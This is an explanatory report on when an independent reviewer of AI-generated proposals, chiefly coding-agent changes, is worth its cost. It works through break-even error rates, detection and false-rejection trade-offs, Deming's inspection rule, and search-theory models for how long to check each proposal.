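# When an independent reviewer of AI-generated proposals is worth its cost

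## What a review layer does and what it can get wrong

Many organisations let an AI system prepare work that takes effect only after a person or another program approves it. Each piece of work is a *proposal*, which may be a software change, a decision to pay an insurance claim, a report for a client or an answer to a customer. The AI system is the *proposer*, and the person, model or program that approves or rejects the proposal is the *reviewer*. A *review layer* consists of one or more reviewers and the rule that turns their verdicts into a decision.

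A review layer takes time and money, and reviewers make mistakes too. It is worth having if it lowers total expected cost, which is the average cost per proposal of checking, repairs, delays and damage from errors that get through. Whether it does depends on how often the proposer is wrong, how much an error costs, how well the reviewer tells good proposals from bad ones, and how often the proposer and reviewer fail on the same cases.

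### Code review in 2026

Software is the clearest example, because programmers were reviewing each other's work long before AI. A programmer proposes a change to shared code by submitting a pull request, and a colleague reads it and either merges it or sends it back. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and edits code over many steps, submits its changes for review in the same way. The reviewer can also be an AI system. At Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they are merged.

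Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's later filing for a stock-market listing put Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 above 90%, as Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported. The filing does not define a contribution, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out, so the two figures may not be comparable.

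Review has not sped up to match the rate at which agents write code. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace, without anyone planning for it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents have ended that, and Anthropic now describes human code review as "a new bottleneck". Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University found a similar pattern outside the AI laboratories when they studied more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. After the companies introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% on average, but the time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for corrections on nearly twice the share of changes, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The share of staff who review code rose by 14%, and software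 releases showed no statistically significant increase. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average wait to merge a change rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar narrowing among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. AI tools raised coding activity by a cumulative 180% but releases by 30%. The economists attribute the gap to human bottlenecks later in production.

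Some of the excess proposals are never read by a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written changes in popular software repositories had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents. That figure probably overstates how many changes people left unread, since a maintainer may read a change without commenting. Still, an organisation with more proposals than it has time to read must decide which ones are worth reviewing.

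### Four outcomes and what they cost

Here, a proposal is "bad" if the organisation, knowing all the facts, would not want it to take effect as it stands, and "good" otherwise. The reviewer can accept or reject either kind, so there are four possible outcomes, each with its own consequences.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good proposal** | Good accepted: the change takes effect as intended. Cost: c | Good rejected: sound work goes back or gets lost. Cost: c + F |
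| **Bad proposal** | Bad escaped: the error takes effect. Cost: c + L | Bad caught: someone has to repair it. Cost: c + R |

The review cost, c, appears in all four cells because the reviewer spends time or computing power whatever the verdict. In code, an escaped error might bring down a service or open a security hole. If the reviewer catches the error, the agent or an engineer still has to fix it. A false rejection is easy to overlook because nothing breaks, but someone has to answer a baseless objection or rewrite working code, and the change arrives late.

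Three rates determine how often each outcome occurs. The values in the last column are for a hypothetical firm whose coding agent submits 1,000 changes a month.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Error rate: the share of proposals that are bad before any review | 5% |
| d | Detection rate: the share of the proposer's bad proposals that the reviewer rejects | 60% |
| f | False-rejection rate: the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects | 10% |
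| L | Loss from an escaped error | $1,000 |
| c | Cost of one review | $10 |
| R | Cost of repairing a caught error | $100 |
| F | Cost of a false rejection | $50 |

Of the firm's 1,000 changes, 50 are bad. With no review all 50 take effect and cost $50,000, or $50 per change (q × L). With the reviewer in place, 30 of the bad changes go back for repair and 20 escape, while 95 of the 950 good changes also go back. Weighting each cost by how often it arises gives the expected cost per change:

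c + q(1 − d)L + qdR + (1 − q)fF = 10 + 20 + 3 + 4.75 = $37.75

The review layer therefore saves the firm $12.25 per change. The saving shrinks as the agent's error rate falls, and it reaches zero at the break-even rate, q*.

The costs vary far more between settings than these round numbers suggest. Osmani makes the amount of review depend largely on a change's "blast radius", meaning what happens when it breaks, which is roughly L. For a hobby project with no users, L may be close to zero. It is far higher in one of the tasks Ahuja (2026) used in *The Checking Problem* to test AI tools on the document work of regulated financial firms. The task was to screen the parties named in a document against a reference list, where a missed match is a regulatory incident and a false match is only an operational cost.

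The cost of a review can also depend on who wrote the proposal. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A firm that estimates c from reviews of human-written work may set it too low.

### Why accuracy is the wrong summary

The share of a reviewer's verdicts that are correct doesn't show whether the reviewer is worth its cost. If 5% of changes are bad, a reviewer that approves everything is 95% accurate but catches none of the bad changes. The reviewer in the example judges 30 bad changes and 855 good ones correctly, so it is only 88.5% accurate, but it saves the firm money.

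Two reviewers with the same accuracy can also have opposite effects. Suppose a second reviewer misses all 50 bad changes and wrongly rejects 65 good ones. It makes 115 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts, so it is also 88.5% accurate, but the firm pays $63.25 per change, more than it would with no review. Accuracy weights every mistake equally, although an escaped error here costs twenty times as much as a false rejection. Good changes also outnumber bad ones nineteen to one, so accuracy mostly reflects how the reviewer treats good changes.

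Pooling results from different kinds of work hides just as much. One of the four models in Ahuja's tests was right on 92.7% of items across six tasks but on only 31.9% in reconciliation, the task of checking whether a closing balance follows from an opening balance and a list of transactions. The model was acting as a proposer, so the pooled figure hides a very high q for reconciliation. A reviewer's d and f can also vary by task.

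People who receive the reviewer's decisions notice how often a rejection is deserved, which neither d nor f directly measures. In the example, the reviewer sends back 125 changes, of which 30 are bad, so 76% of its rejections hit good work even though it passes 90% of the good changes it sees. This is again because bad proposals are rare. There are so many more good changes that the 10% it rejects outnumber the bad ones it catches.

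OpenAI met this problem when it built an automated code reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) judge each finding by a formula much like the expected-cost line: the probability that the finding is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of a human checking it, minus the probability that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. The team accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that developers will bypass a noisy tool, which then catches nothing.

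### What real records reveal about the rates

Organisations can fill in the two-by-two table for an actual reviewer only if they know which proposals were good, and they rarely know that. Most published figures cover only one cell or one row.

Anthropic reviewed past incidents on its claude.ai service and estimated that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. This estimate is valuable because detection rates based on real failures are rare. However, these bugs had slipped past the checks in place at the time, and Anthropic attributes the code to its engineers, so the rate could be different for agent-written changes. Anthropic also gives no false-rejection rate, which matters because a reviewer that rejected a third of all changes at random would, on average, also catch a third of the bugs.

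The most suggestive evidence on false rejections comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, to judge 296 AI-generated changes. To gauge the noise in their decisions, it also collected verdicts on 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved 68% of those. If all 47 were good, the false-rejection rate was about a third. This estimate is rough because the sample was small, the decisions were hypothetical and some of the merged changes may have had real faults, but it is still a reason not to treat human verdicts as ground truth when scoring a machine.

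Merge records are plentiful, but they are poor evidence of whether a reviewer was right. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually inspected 717 agent-written changes and concluded that outcomes alone cannot measure an agent's performance, because rejections mix the agent's failures with reasons of project workflow and with cases where nobody recorded a reason. The same problem affects a comparison in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), where changes reviewed only by AI merged 45.20% of the time, against 68.37% for changes reviewed only by humans. The AI reviewers may have been too harsh, they may have received weaker changes, or people may have lost interest, since abandonment was also higher in the AI-only group. The study's analysis of the review comments is more direct evidence of false alarms. Across 98 closed changes with AI-only review, 12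 of 13 AI reviewers averaged less than 60% useful comments.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Organisations often ask for an *independent* reviewer, and the word covers three different properties.

A reviewer can be independent in the sense that someone or something other than the proposer gives the verdict. An AI system that rereads its own output lacks this independence. When Ahuja added such a second pass to tools that already had to cite sources and state their confidence, average accuracy stayed at 94.8% while the time per task nearly doubled. A reviewer can also be only partly separate from the proposer. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are trained separately for different tasks, but they are the same underlying model.

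A reviewer can also be independent by judging from evidence that did not come through the proposer. A reviewer that reads only the lines an agent changed and the agent's description of them depends on the agent for nearly all its evidence. It can gather its own by running the code or reading the parts of the program that the change affects. Trębacz and colleagues found that a GPT-5 reviewer that could read the whole repository and execute code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that could not.

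In the remaining, statistical sense, a reviewer is independent if knowing that the proposer got a case wrong gives no reason to expect the reviewer to get it wrong too. Only this property enters the arithmetic directly, through d, the share of *this proposer's* bad proposals that the reviewer rejects. A separate party or separate information lowers expected cost only by changing one of the quantities in the formula, usually d. Suppose the imaginary firm's reviewer catches 60% of the errors that human programmers make but only 30% of the agent's. The expected cost rises to $51.25 per change, and the firm would do better to drop the review. OpenAI's reviewer found known bugs less often in Codex-written code than in human-written code. This suggests a similar pattern but does not settle the matter, because the test covered only bugs that people had already identified, and the Codex code may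 have been harder for any reviewer to check.

An episode from Ahuja's own study shows that the three properties don't always occur together. To guard against errors in the statistics, a second program recomputed them using different algorithms and no code from the first. Both programs relied on the same answer key, which wrongly listed one client as meeting thresholds that the client's figures fell below. As a result, two of the models under test lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because its answer contained the same error as the key. Every automated check passed, and Ahuja found the error only because one result looked implausible.

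## When one review pays for itself

A review pays for itself when the errors it catches would have cost more than the checking and the false alarms. An organisation that knows these costs, and how often the reviewer catches errors and raises false alarms, can work out how unreliable the proposer has to be for a review to pay for itself.

### The break-even error rate

As before, the expected cost per proposal is qL without review, and with review it is

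c + q(1 − d)L + qdR + (1 − q)fF

Review pays when this total is less than qL. Subtracting the second and third terms from both sides leaves the condition

qd(L − R) > c + (1 − q)fF

On the left is the saving. The reviewer catches a bad proposal in a share qd of all cases, and each time the organisation pays R instead of L. On the right is the price of that saving. Collecting the terms in q gives the break-even error rate:

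q* = (c + fF) / (d(L − R) + fF)

If c is greater than d(L − R), q* is above 100%. The review then costs more than it would save even if the proposal were certain to be bad, so no error rate can justify it.

Suppose the software firm now puts an AI reviewer on its billing code, where an escaped error costs $2,000. The reviewer costs $5 per change, catches 80% of bad changes and rejects 10% of good ones. A repair and a false rejection each cost $100. The table gives the cost per change for two coding agents, one of which is wrong ten times as often as the other.

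| Cost per change | q = 5% | q = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Review | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Escaped errors | $20.00 | $2.00 |
| Repairs | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| False rejections | $9.50 | $9.95 |
| **Total with review** | **$38.50** | **$17.35** |
| **Total without review** | **$100.00** | **$10.00** |

The same reviewer saves the firm $61.50 per change with the first agent but loses it $7.35 per change with the second, which makes too few bad changes to justify the cost of review. Among 1,000 of the second agent's changes, five are bad and the reviewer catches four, which saves $7,600 after repairs. But the reviews cost $5,000, and the roughly 100 good changes that the reviewer rejects cost another $9,950. The reviewer breaks even when about 0.98% of changes are bad (15/1,530), or roughly one in 100.

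Paying for a better proposer can therefore be an alternative to paying for review. In a small test with 20 sets of documents, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compared a larger Claude model working alone with a smaller one whose drafts went through review. No errors escaped in either case, but the reviewed drafts cost 2.2 times as much.

### A verdict has to change the decision

If the reviewer in the example were free, the break-even rate would still be 0.65%. Below that rate, the firm would do better to ignore the reviewer's rejections. With the agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time, only 3.9% of rejected changes are bad. Letting a rejected change through would cost $77 on average, while acting on the rejection costs $100 whether or not the objection is right.

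For a free reviewer, the condition is easiest to read in terms of odds:

q/(1 − q) > (f/d) × F/(L − R)

The ratio d/f is the reviewer's *likelihood ratio*. Here it is 8, because the reviewer is eight times as likely to reject a bad change as a good one. With a higher ratio, a rejection is worth acting on even when errors are rarer. Doctors face the same calculation with diagnostic tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* uses likelihood ratios to work out when a tuberculosis test is worth doing.

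A check has value only if at least one possible result would change what happens next. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this principle to work by Howard in 1966 and gives a short proof. A reassuring result lowers the estimated risk and a worrying one raises it, but the average over both is exactly the risk before the check. So if someone will take the same action whatever the check finds, it costs c and saves nothing. A firm that merges every change on schedule, whatever its reviewer thinks, is in this position.

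The paper's example is an AI agent that remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably send routine printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, but a mistake would cost more in the second.

A check can also be useless because the risk is too high. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* compares two patients in Uganda, both with HIV and suspected tuberculosis. The doctor would withhold treatment from the first patient after a negative result on Xpert, a tuberculosis test. The second patient is so likely to have the disease that the doctor would treat even after a negative result, so the test isn't worth running.

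### When the proposer is too unreliable to review

An AI system can likewise be wrong so often that reviewing its work is a waste of money. To find that error rate, we measure all costs relative to a good proposal that takes effect at once, and assume that abandoning the agent's change costs the firm $300. This might be the change's value to the firm, or the cost of having an engineer write it by hand.

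In the example, the expected cost with a reviewer is 15 + 470q dollars, which is less than the $300 cost of abandoning a change only while q is below about 61%. Accepting everything unread costs 2,000q dollars, which reaches $300 at an error rate of 15%. The firm should therefore accept changes unread when the error rate is below 0.98%, review them between 0.98% and 61%, and abandon them above that. Without a reviewer, it would have to give up on any agent that was wrong more than 15% of the time. The reviewer is most valuable at that 15% error rate, where review costs $85.50 and both alternatives cost $300.

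Pauker and Kassirer described the same three zones for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should neither test nor treat if the disease is unlikely enough, treat without testing if it is likely enough, and test only if the probability is between those two thresholds. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

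The 61% limit assumes that the firm implements every approved change, which stops being sensible well below that error rate. At an error rate of 50%, about 18% of approved changes are still bad, so implementing an approved change costs $364 on average, while abandoning it costs $300. The two costs are equal at an error rate of about 44%. Above that rate, the firm would do better to discard the approved changes and keep only those that the reviewer rejected and an engineer then repaired. This odd policy makes sense only if repairs are cheap and always work.

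Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a model in which the agent drops an action that fails its check. As the harm from a wrong action rises, the best choice moves from going ahead, to checking first, to declining without a check. If checking is too expensive, checking first is never the best choice. If the check can make mistakes, then above some level of harm even a favourable result would not justify going ahead. A perfect check that is cheap enough stays worthwhile however great the harm.

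### Deming's rule for a perfect inspector

Factories faced this problem long before AI. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician Deming (1989) considered whether a manufacturer should test the parts it buys or send them straight to the production line. He assumed an inspector who never makes a mistake, so d = 1 and f = 0, and the break-even rate becomes c/(L − R), or roughly c/L if repairs are cheap. The factory should inspect every part if q is above this rate and none if q is below it.

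The rule is all-or-none because Deming assumes a stable production process. Every part then has the same chance of being bad, so the calculation gives the same answer for each, and testing a sample reveals nothing about the rest. He also assumes that the factory tests the finished product before shipping, that a bad part always makes the product fail this test and a good part never does, and that replacement parts are available. The basic rule covers one kind of part at a time.

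One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that spent 30 cents testing each integrated circuit it bought. Replacing a bad circuit in a partly built set cost about $30, so testing would pay for itself only if more than 1% of the circuits were bad. The actual rate was about 0.015%. The unnecessary tests added $17.76 to the cost of a set with 60 circuits, almost 10% of its manufacturing cost.

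SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) illustrates the rule with playing cards. Clubs represent defective parts, so the defect rate q is 25%. When inspecting a card costs $1 and missing a club costs $10, the break-even rate is 10% and it pays to inspect every card. When those costs are $2 and $5, the break-even rate is 40% and it is better to inspect none.

Another of Deming's examples, from the Irving Trust bank in New York, supported checking every transaction. A check cost 25 cents and an error corrected later cost $500, so checking would break even at one error in 2,000 transactions if checkers found every error. The actual error rate was twice that, at one in 1,000. However, Deming also remarks that people checking this kind of work may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. If they find two-thirds, the break-even rate rises to one in 1,333. If they find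 half, it rises to one in 1,000, and the bank gains nothing from checking.

Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until inspection was unnecessary. In 1985 Emmanuel Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases in which the rule favoured full inspection and found that inspecting everything had saved money. In several of them, though, the process did not improve enough over a long period, so full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

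Two of Deming's assumptions fit AI proposals badly. A bad software change may pass every later test and cause damage months afterwards. The error rate may also jump when the firm updates its model or gives the agent a new kind of work. For factories whose supply is this unpredictable, Deming recommends rules by Joyce Orsini that depend mainly on costs. The factory should inspect everything if a bad part costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, it should test 200 parts and inspect the rest of the batch only if it finds a bad one. Even a factory that has stopped routine inspection should keep checking some incoming parts, or it won't know when the error rate has changed.

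### Allowing for errors that remain after review

A recent rule for financial documents drops the assumption that reviewers are perfect. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, considers software that reads amounts, dates and account numbers from invoices and bank statements. For each value, the organisation can accept the software's reading or send it to a person. In this report's notation, Lonkar proves that review has the lower expected loss when

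q > (error rate remaining after review) + c/L

The error rate after review matters even if reviews are almost free. If human reviewers leave 1% of values wrong however good the software is, perhaps because they add mistakes, reviewing output with an error rate below 1% increases the number of errors.

If reviewers miss some errors but never introduce any, the remaining error rate is q(1 − d), and the condition becomes q > c/(dL). For the billing reviewer, this gives a break-even rate of 0.31%, compared with 0.25% from the simple c/L rule and 0.98% from the full formula. Most of the gap between 0.31% and 0.98% comes from false rejections, which the basic condition leaves out. They cost the firm about $10 per change, twice as much as the reviews.

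Leaving out false alarms may be reasonable for the documents Lonkar has in mind, because a person who doubts a correctly read amount can check it against the invoice within seconds. It would be a mistake for software, where an engineer may spend an hour answering a baseless objection. With the better of the two coding agents, a review would meet Lonkar's condition even though it raises the firm's costs from $10 to $17.35 per change.

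### Comparing the cost of checking with the cost of production

The break-even formula compares reviewing an AI system's work with accepting it unread. In regulated work, accepting it unread is often not an option, so the choice is between checking the AI's output and having a person do the job. Ahuja argues that the ratio between these two costs decides which tasks suit AI. Checking a fee that a tool has copied from a long fund document takes much less effort than finding it, so the tool is worth using even if a person checks every item. When a task is mostly judgement, checking the answer takes nearly as much effort as reaching it, so the tool saves little.

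The running example supports the argument but also suggests that the ratio isn't enough by itself. Suppose that doing the work by hand costs $300, that people do it correctly, and that the AI is wrong 5% of the time. With the same detection and false-rejection rates, escaped errors, repairs and false rejections add $33.50 to the cost of each review. Using the AI with review is then cheaper as long as a review costs less than $266.50, or 89% of the cost of doing the work by hand. If an escaped error costs $20,000 instead of $2,000, the limit falls to $86.50, or 29%. A task can therefore be fairly cheap to check and still be better left to people, because the reviewer misses some errors.

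Ahuja measured how much of each tool's output a person would have to check, but not how long checking takes compared with doing the work. The division between tasks that suit AI and tasks that don't is therefore plausible, but these experiments don't establish where that division is.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) defines a different ratio, the "Verification Tax", as the cost of tests, reviews, security checks and rework divided by the cost of running the agent. It can be high because the task is risky, the agent is weak or the checks are wasteful, and the paper warns against simply minimising it. It also rises whenever agents become cheaper to run, even if review is as useful as before. The cost of generation doesn't appear in q*, because the firm has already paid it when it decides whether to review.

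Cheaper generation can still affect the decision indirectly, by making reviewers scarcer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation costs are falling quickly while slow feedback and a shortage of experts raise the cost of verification, so organisations will be tempted to use unverified work. If a shortage raised the cost of a billing review from $5 to $60, the break-even rate would rise from 0.98% to 4.6%, and review would barely be worth its cost even for the agent that is wrong 5% of the time.

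Review tends to look like a bad investment when calculations count only computing costs. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that having a small model check every step of a coding agent's work cost 2.1 to 2.3 times as much as running the agent alone. In that comparison, checks could pay for themselves only by shortening the agent's work. A firm that would lose $2,000 from an undetected error also has reason to pay for checks that might prevent that loss.

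### How sensitive the answer is

Most firms know some of these inputs only roughly. The break-even rate in the billing example is 0.98%, and the next table shows the new rate when one input changes at a time.

| Input | Starting value | q* at half the value | q* at double the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from an escaped error (L) | $2,000 | 2.05% | 0.48% |
| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 1.95% | 0.79% (at 100%, the maximum) |
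| False-rejection rate (f) | 10% | 0.66% | 1.62% |
| Cost of a false rejection (F) | $100 | 0.66% | 1.62% |
| Cost of a review (c) | $5 | 0.82% | 1.31% |
| Cost of a repair (R) | $100 | 0.96% | 1.03% |

The break-even rate depends most on the loss from an escaped error and the detection rate, and hardly at all on the repair cost. No single change in the table pushes it much above 2%, so reviewing an agent that is wrong 5% of the time still pays if one of the firm's estimates is off by a factor of two. But the review can lose money if several estimates are wrong at once. If L and d are half what the firm believes and f is double, the break-even rate is 6.6%, above the agent's 5% error rate.

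The formula also assumes that repairs work. If only 80% of repairs succeeded in the billing example, the break-even rate would rise to 1.24%. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) tested this kind of assumption in a simulation of SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. An AI system flagged 80% of the errors it could in principle detect, and people corrected 80% of the real errors among its flags. Lowering either rate alone to 60% left 17 jurisdictions able to reach the payment-error target by reviewing only flagged cases.

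Changing one input at a time can mislead when two of them move together. Many reviewers can be made more or less strict, and a stricter reviewer catches more errors but also rejects more good work. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that doctors test too little when they treat a medical test's accuracy as fixed, because the best cut-off for a positive result depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Suppose the billing reviewer could reject only the changes it was surest were bad, catching 70% of bad changes and rejecting 1% of good ones. The break-even rate would fall to 0.45%, and review would pay for itself even for the agent that is wrong only 0.5% of the time.

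### The inputs that firms seldom measure

Firms are more likely to have the proposer's error rate than any other input, since, according to Ahuja, every pilot reports accuracy. But a short run of good results isn't enough to justify dropping review. By a standard formula that Lonkar gives, the billing firm would need to audit about 305 randomly chosen changes and find no errors to be 95% confident that its agent's error rate is below 0.98%.

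Firms know much less about their reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident in their work but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for a measured detection rate.

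*READY or Not* (2026) recommends that organisations either measure how often review succeeds or state that they are assuming a figure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) asks the companies that build the most advanced models to test how many planted flaws get past both their AI monitors and their staff. False rejections also need measuring. Lonkar's list of things to record includes how often reviewers change output that was already correct, but the paper is theoretical and contains no measurements.

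The loss from an escaped error is the hardest input to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic of Deming's rule but points out that most of the damage from a defective product is to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. Deming thought it impossible to estimate what a company loses when dissatisfied customers leave and put others off. A firm can still calculate how large the loss must be for review to break even. With the agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time, the billing review pays for itself if an escaped error costs more than about $3,840. Managers who can't put a figure on L may still be able to judge whether it exceeds that amount.

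## How thoroughly to check each proposal

The break-even formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but a reviewer who spends longer on a proposal will usually find more problems. An organisation that decides to review proposals must therefore also decide when the reviewer should stop checking each one.

### Checking as a search

Solomon Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* treats checking as a search, using a theory that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. Suppose a proposal contains an error that would take the reviewer t minutes to find on average. If the reviewer is as likely to find it in one minute as in the next, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

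d = 1 − exp(−V/t)

A reviewer who spends t minutes on a proposal finds 63% of its errors. Doubling the time raises this to 86%, and tripling it to 95%, so the reviewer finds fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains where this curve comes from. When an aircraft wanders over an area of sea looking for a raft, each short stretch of its path has a small chance of passing close enough to find it, and the search fails only if every stretch misses. Multiplying the stretches' chances of missing gives the exponential term. The curve flattens because the aircraft spends more and more of its time over water it has already searched. If it flew evenly spaced parallel lines with a perfect sensor, it would never cover the same water twice, and its chance of success would rise in a straight line to 100%.

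Skimming a long report for anything that looks wrong is like a random search, which can cover some parts twice and miss others. Checking each figure against its source is closer to a systematic search. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a reviewer who picks claims at random but never checks the same one twice. If one claim in 100 is false, checking ten finds it 10% of the time, and checking all 100 always finds it.

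### When to stop looking

On the exponential curve, the reviewer should continue as long as another minute saves more than it costs. After V minutes, the chance that the proposal contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is q × exp(−V/t). Another minute has roughly a 1/t chance of finding that error, which would save L − R. With all costs in minutes of work, the extra minute is worthwhile if

q × exp(−V/t) × (L − R)/t > 1

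The reviewer should therefore stop when the chance of an undiscovered error has fallen to t/(L − R), the *checking threshold*. If the proposer's error rate is already below this threshold, checking isn't worth starting. Otherwise, the best checking time is

V = t × ln(q/threshold)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, and an escaped error costs 600 minutes. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table gives the best policy for proposers of different quality.

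| Error rate (q) | Checking time | Errors found (d) | Proposals with an escaped error | Expected cost | Expected cost unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% | 25.8 min | 180 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 min | 60 min |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 0.85% | 14.4 min | 30 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% | 9.5 min | 12 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 min | 6 min |
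| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% | 3 min | 3 min |

The share of proposals with an escaped error stays at 0.85% until the proposer is good enough that its work doesn't need checking, because the reviewer always stops at the same remaining risk. Until then, a better proposer only lets the reviewer reach that point sooner.

The time saved depends on the ratio between the old and new error rates. Cutting the error rate tenfold saves 2.3t, or 11.5 minutes in the example, provided the new rate is still above the threshold. If errors are serious enough to put the threshold below 0.1%, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy saves as much checking time as going from 90% to 99%, though the gain looks much smaller on a leaderboard.

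Making errors easier to find reduces the number that escape. If the proposer attached sources or tests that halved t to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would halve too. At a 10% error rate, review time would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. At a 1% error rate, it would rise from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checking would be a better use of time.

The billing firm can apply the same reasoning in dollars. Its AI reviewer catches 80% of bad changes for $5, so t is $3.11 if detection follows an exponential curve. For the agent that is wrong 5% of the time, the firm should spend about $10.60 per change. That would raise the detection rate to 97% and lower the total cost from $38.50 to $28.23, assuming the reviewer still rejects 10% of good changes.

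The formula gives the wrong result for the agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time. That error rate is above the 0.16% threshold, so some checking appears worthwhile, but Lijo's model, like Lonkar's rule, leaves out false alarms. False alarms alone would cost the firm about as much as having no review.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive the same threshold and logarithmic rule, but also account for the work that waits while a reviewer is busy. The longer the queue, the more work each minute of checking delays, and the higher the threshold. In one of their examples, a rise in the number of risky drafts pushes the threshold from about 11% to 33%, which gives reviewers good reason to pass more drafts unread even though more of them are bad.

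They also allow for errors that a reviewer would never find, however long the search. If these make up a tenth of all errors and the error rate is 10%, then 1% of proposals contain an error the reviewer can't find, in addition to the 0.85% with an error that escapes because the reviewer stops looking. A better proposer does reduce escaped errors in this case, because it makes fewer of the errors that the reviewer can't find.

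### The cost of trusting the proposer too much

To choose the right checking time, the reviewer needs to know the proposer's error rate. Suppose the reviewer believes it is m times lower than it really is. The reviewer then stops t × ln m minutes too early, and m times as many errors escape. Those extra errors cost t(m − 1) minutes, so the net loss is

t(m − 1 − ln m)

In the example, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten saves 11.5 minutes of checking per proposal but causes 45 minutes of extra damage, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. The reviewer would seem to have become more efficient if only review time were measured.

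Overestimating the error rate loses much less time than underestimating it. Overestimating by a factor of ten adds 11.5 minutes of checking and prevents 4.5 minutes of damage, for a net loss of 7 minutes. Underestimating loses more because the damage grows in proportion to m, the factor by which the estimate is off, while wasted checking time grows only with the logarithm of m. The difference hardly matters for small errors. At a factor of two, underestimating loses 1.5 minutes and overestimating loses 1 minute.

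The formula assumes that the over-trusting reviewer still does some checking. If the true error rate is 5% and the reviewer believes it is 0.5%, the reviewer skips the check and the loss is 15.6 minutes.

Experiments with people show a similar pattern, though they don't establish its cause. Lijo revisits a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes on average, and 60% got the right answer. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got it right. The AI was therefore worth using only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted the AI too much, and they may also have checked little because little depended on their answers in an experiment.

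Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. With the AI's output, the clinician took about a third less time but matched the experts' full diagnosis in 15 cases, compared with 17 without it. The AI alone matched it in 14. They estimate from their model that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. They present this only as an illustration, and a difference of two cases could easily be chance. Still, the example suggests that t can be very long when errors are hard to see.

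### Where the formulas break down

The formulas depend on the exponential curve. Some reviewers find the obvious errors at once and then make little progress, while others find almost nothing until they have understood the whole proposal. When Lijo simulated curves of both kinds, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate no longer stayed constant.

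Lijo proves that, for any curve, a reviewer who trusts the proposer more never has reason to check for longer, so over-trust can't reduce the number of escaped errors. Over-trust made the work faster and worse in 11 of 12 simulated comparisons and made no difference in the other.

If the curve is a straight line, every minute of checking is worth the same until the check is complete, so the reviewer should check either everything or nothing. This is Deming's all-or-none rule applied to the parts of one proposal instead of the items in a batch.

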